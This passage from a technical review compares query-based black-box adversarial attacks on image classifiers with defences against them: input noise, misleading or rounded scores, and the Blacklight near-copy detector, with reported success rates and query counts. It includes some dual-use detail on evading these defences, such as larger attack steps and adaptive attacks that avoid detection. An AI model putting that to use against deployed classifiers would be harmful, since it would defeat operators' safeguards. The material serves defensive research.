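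$$M = \left(\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.05}{0.005}\right)^2 = 200$$

pairs, or 400 queries instead of 2.

NES doesn't need such certainty about each direction, because it averages over many. If the typical loss difference is $\Delta$ and the error in each loss is $s$, it needs about

$$1 + \frac{2s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

times as many directions to reach the same cosine with the true gradient, as long as there are still far fewer directions than dimensions. In the example that is 51 times as many. The attacker can reduce the factor by taking larger steps. Steps five times as long raise the difference to about 0.05, and the factor falls to 3.

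By the same formula, a good prior should also reduce the harm that noise does to an attack. In the earlier example, a space of 1,568 dimensions held a quarter of the gradient's squared length. A random step inside that space changes the loss about 4.9 times as much as an equally long step among all 150,528 pixel values, so the factor again falls from 51 to about 3.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. Their theory also depends on a ratio, the size of the defender's noise divided by the size of the attacker's steps. They tested it with untargeted attacks, a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, and tuned each attack's step size and number of repeated queries to suit the defence. These are the success rates and mean query counts for an ImageNet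 ResNet-50:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 100%, 1,032 | 98%, 329 | 100%, 77 |
| Noise | 73.0% | 75.5%, 3,042 | 46.4%, 391 | 89.9%, 82 |
| Larger noise, classifier fine-tuned on noisy images | 71.2% | 57.9%, 2,489 | 39.7%, 496 | 85.4%, 1,010 |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 27.6%, 2,113 | 58.4%, 1,092 | 84.1%, 1,109 |
| Adversarial training and larger noise | 58.2% | 13.6%, 2,557 | 19.0%, 448 | 61.4%, 1,306 |

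Noise alone lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on ImageNet and three on CIFAR-10, much less than adversarial training did. On the undefended classifier, Bandits' hand-designed priors cut the queries to about a third of what NES needed, but noise reduced Bandits' success rate far more. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 97% to 52%, while that of NES fell from 99% to 95%. Bandits updates its running estimate of the gradient with a single pair of queries per step, which saves queries but probably lets noise swamp most of the updates.

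Square Attack lost much less, probably because each of its squares changes pixel values by as much as the bound allows, which produces larger loss differences. In a separate ImageNet test with a limit of 10,000 queries, sending every query ten times raised Square Attack's success rate from 65% to 83% but lowered NES's from 24% to 22%, because the repeats left NES fewer steps.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reported that adding a little noise to the input could stop most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues argue that such results overestimate how well small noise defends a model, because the attacker can respond with larger steps. When the attacker and defender both used noise of 0.01, NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images.

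Qin and colleagues left out attacks that use surrogates, so their results don't show whether TREMBA or CG-Attack would keep its advantage. BlackboxBench partly fills this gap. Its noise defence raised the number of queries but lowered success rates only slightly, and MCG again needed the fewest queries. Neither study isolates how much a learned search space helps against noise, so the calculation above remains untested.

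### Misleading, rounded or missing scores

A defender can also alter the scores after the classifier has computed them. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) change the logits slightly so that the loss appears to improve when the attacker moves in the wrong direction. The change is systematic, so averaging repeated queries wouldn't remove it. They report that a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet with this defence had 80.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack at a perturbation bound of 8/255, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training. They also report no loss of accuracy on clean images. In BlackboxBench, the defence also markedly reduced the success rates of score-based attacks.

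This defence disrupts the search but leaves most labels unchanged, so a perturbation that fools the classifier at the first query should still fool it. That may be one reason MCG, which gets much of its advantage before any search begins, lost so little. Researchers are still developing defences of this kind, including Random Logit Scaling in 2026.

If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, 0.603 and 0.602 both come back as 0.60, and the attacker measures no difference. Meta Attack would probably perform much worse, because it measures the effect of tiny changes to single pixel values. CG-Attack only ranks 20 quite different perturbations, so it should tolerate rounding better, at least until many of them tie. If a service lists only its top few classes, a targeted attack can't compute its loss until the chosen class appears on the list.

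*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes truncated or noisy probabilities as an easy defence against score-based attacks. Some tests of learned priors have used services with restricted outputs, but TREMBA's ten-image trial on Google Cloud Vision mostly succeeded without any search. None of those tests varied the rounding or the length of the output list on a fixed target.

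Ordinary gradient estimation needs far more queries when the target returns only labels. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) tested the score-based and label-only versions of NES in targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries. On ImageNet, the score-based version succeeded on 99% of images with an average of 11,201 queries, while the label-only version succeeded on 20% with an average of 63,492. On CIFAR-10 the success rates were closer, at 100% and 89%, but the label-only version still needed about five times as many queries.

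TREMBA and Meta Attack both need scores, so neither can run its usual search when the target returns only labels. The loss is then a step function, as in the NATTACK example, and an attacker can follow the gradient of its average once a few draws in each batch succeed. A generator that already fools the target occasionally would supply those draws. Latent-HSJA and LGC instead search a generator's latent space with a method designed for labels.

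Surrogates are still valuable when the target returns only labels. The best label-only attack in BlackboxBench, CISA, uses one to approximate the target's gradient. But against defended targets, two random searches that use no surrogate, SFA and RayS, succeeded on more than 70% of images under every defence tested, while several label-only attacks that estimate gradients succeeded on about 40%.

### Looking for near-copies among the queries

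Almost every search sends the target many versions of the same image, which ordinary users seldom do. The earliest stateful detectors looked for this pattern within each account. Blacklight, built by Li, Shan and colleagues, compares every query with those from all accounts.

Comparing images pixel by pixel is too slow for this. Checking one ImageNet picture against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on the team's server. Blacklight instead reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

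1. Shift the pixel values by secret random amounts and round them to coarse steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Write the values out in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet).
3. Turn each run into a number with a one-way hash, a function that always gives the same output for the same run but is impractical to reverse.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
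5. Flag the query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. Two images that share most of them also share most of their largest hashes, so the 50 largest are enough to recognize a near-copy.

Blacklight detected all eight attacks in the 2022 tests, on every image. On ImageNet, it flagged 95% to 99.6% of each attack's queries. Before the first detection, seven of the attacks got an average of 2 to 8 queries answered, and Boundary Attack got 42. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million harmless ImageNet pictures and 1.74% of video frames of celebrities.

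Later work is less favourable on both counts. The June 2026 study of soft-label timing mixed attack queries with 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of them stills from camera feeds. At its default settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless images in the CIFAR-10 test and 42% in the ImageNet test, and most of the wrongly flagged images were camera stills. A service that receives few camera stills would see fewer errors, but one that processes surveillance footage could hardly use Blacklight without changes.

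Several studies also found that detectors of this type are weaker against attackers who adapt to them. Li and colleagues tested adaptive attackers and found Blacklight robust, but an attack in the June 2026 study evaded it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a detection rate of 0% for an adapted version of its attack.

The June 2026 study proposes a second check to reduce false alarms. Once the detector has found a group of similar queries, it tests whether their scores are correlated over time. An attack bases each query on earlier answers, so its scores tend to drift, while the scores of camera stills should vary independently. The combined detector caught every attack query on CIFAR-10 without a false alarm. On ImageNet, it caught nearly all attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless images. It also withstood one adaptive attack.

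### Does a shorter attack leave less to detect?

Using fewer queries can help an attack evade detection, but only if the attack is very short. In the first version of *Blacklight* (2020), Li, Shan and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from recorded ones. When they kept 50 queries, Blacklight still detected every run of four attacks and 89% of Boundary Attack runs. When they kept 10, detection ranged from 31% for label-only NES to 100% for a combinatorial search. They also simulated attackers who knew the exact gradient at every query. Blacklight detected 81% or 100% of these attacks, depending on the algorithm.

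Most of the query savings reported for learned priors would therefore do little to help an attack avoid detection by Blacklight. A detector that reacts to the second or third near-copy would interrupt a 50-query search about as early as a 200-query one. The timing check allows an attacker more queries, since it needs at least 15 similar queries before it can evaluate a group. On average, it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

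The 2022 *Blacklight* paper includes one close test of a prior. It combined surrogates with NES and with AutoZOOM, which can search a trained decoder's latent space. These attacks still needed 1,473 and 1,240 queries on average, and Blacklight detected them all after two queries. One of the paper's eight main attacks uses a network to choose its search direction, and Blacklight detected it after 5 to 8 queries. Neither this paper nor the June 2026 study tested NATTACK, TREMBA, AdvFlow, Meta Attack, CG-Attack or MCG. The similarity between queries also matters, and neither study measured it for images decoded from those attacks' generators.

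When an attack succeeds on its first query, a stateful detector has no earlier query to compare it with. CG-Attack succeeded on the first query for most CIFAR-10 images when its surrogates matched the target well, as did TREMBA for many ImageNet images under a loose bound. MCG sends the clean image first, so even its fastest successes give the detector two queries to compare. One-query successes are in effect transfer attacks, which Blacklight wasn't designed to stop. Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training that uses examples from several models.
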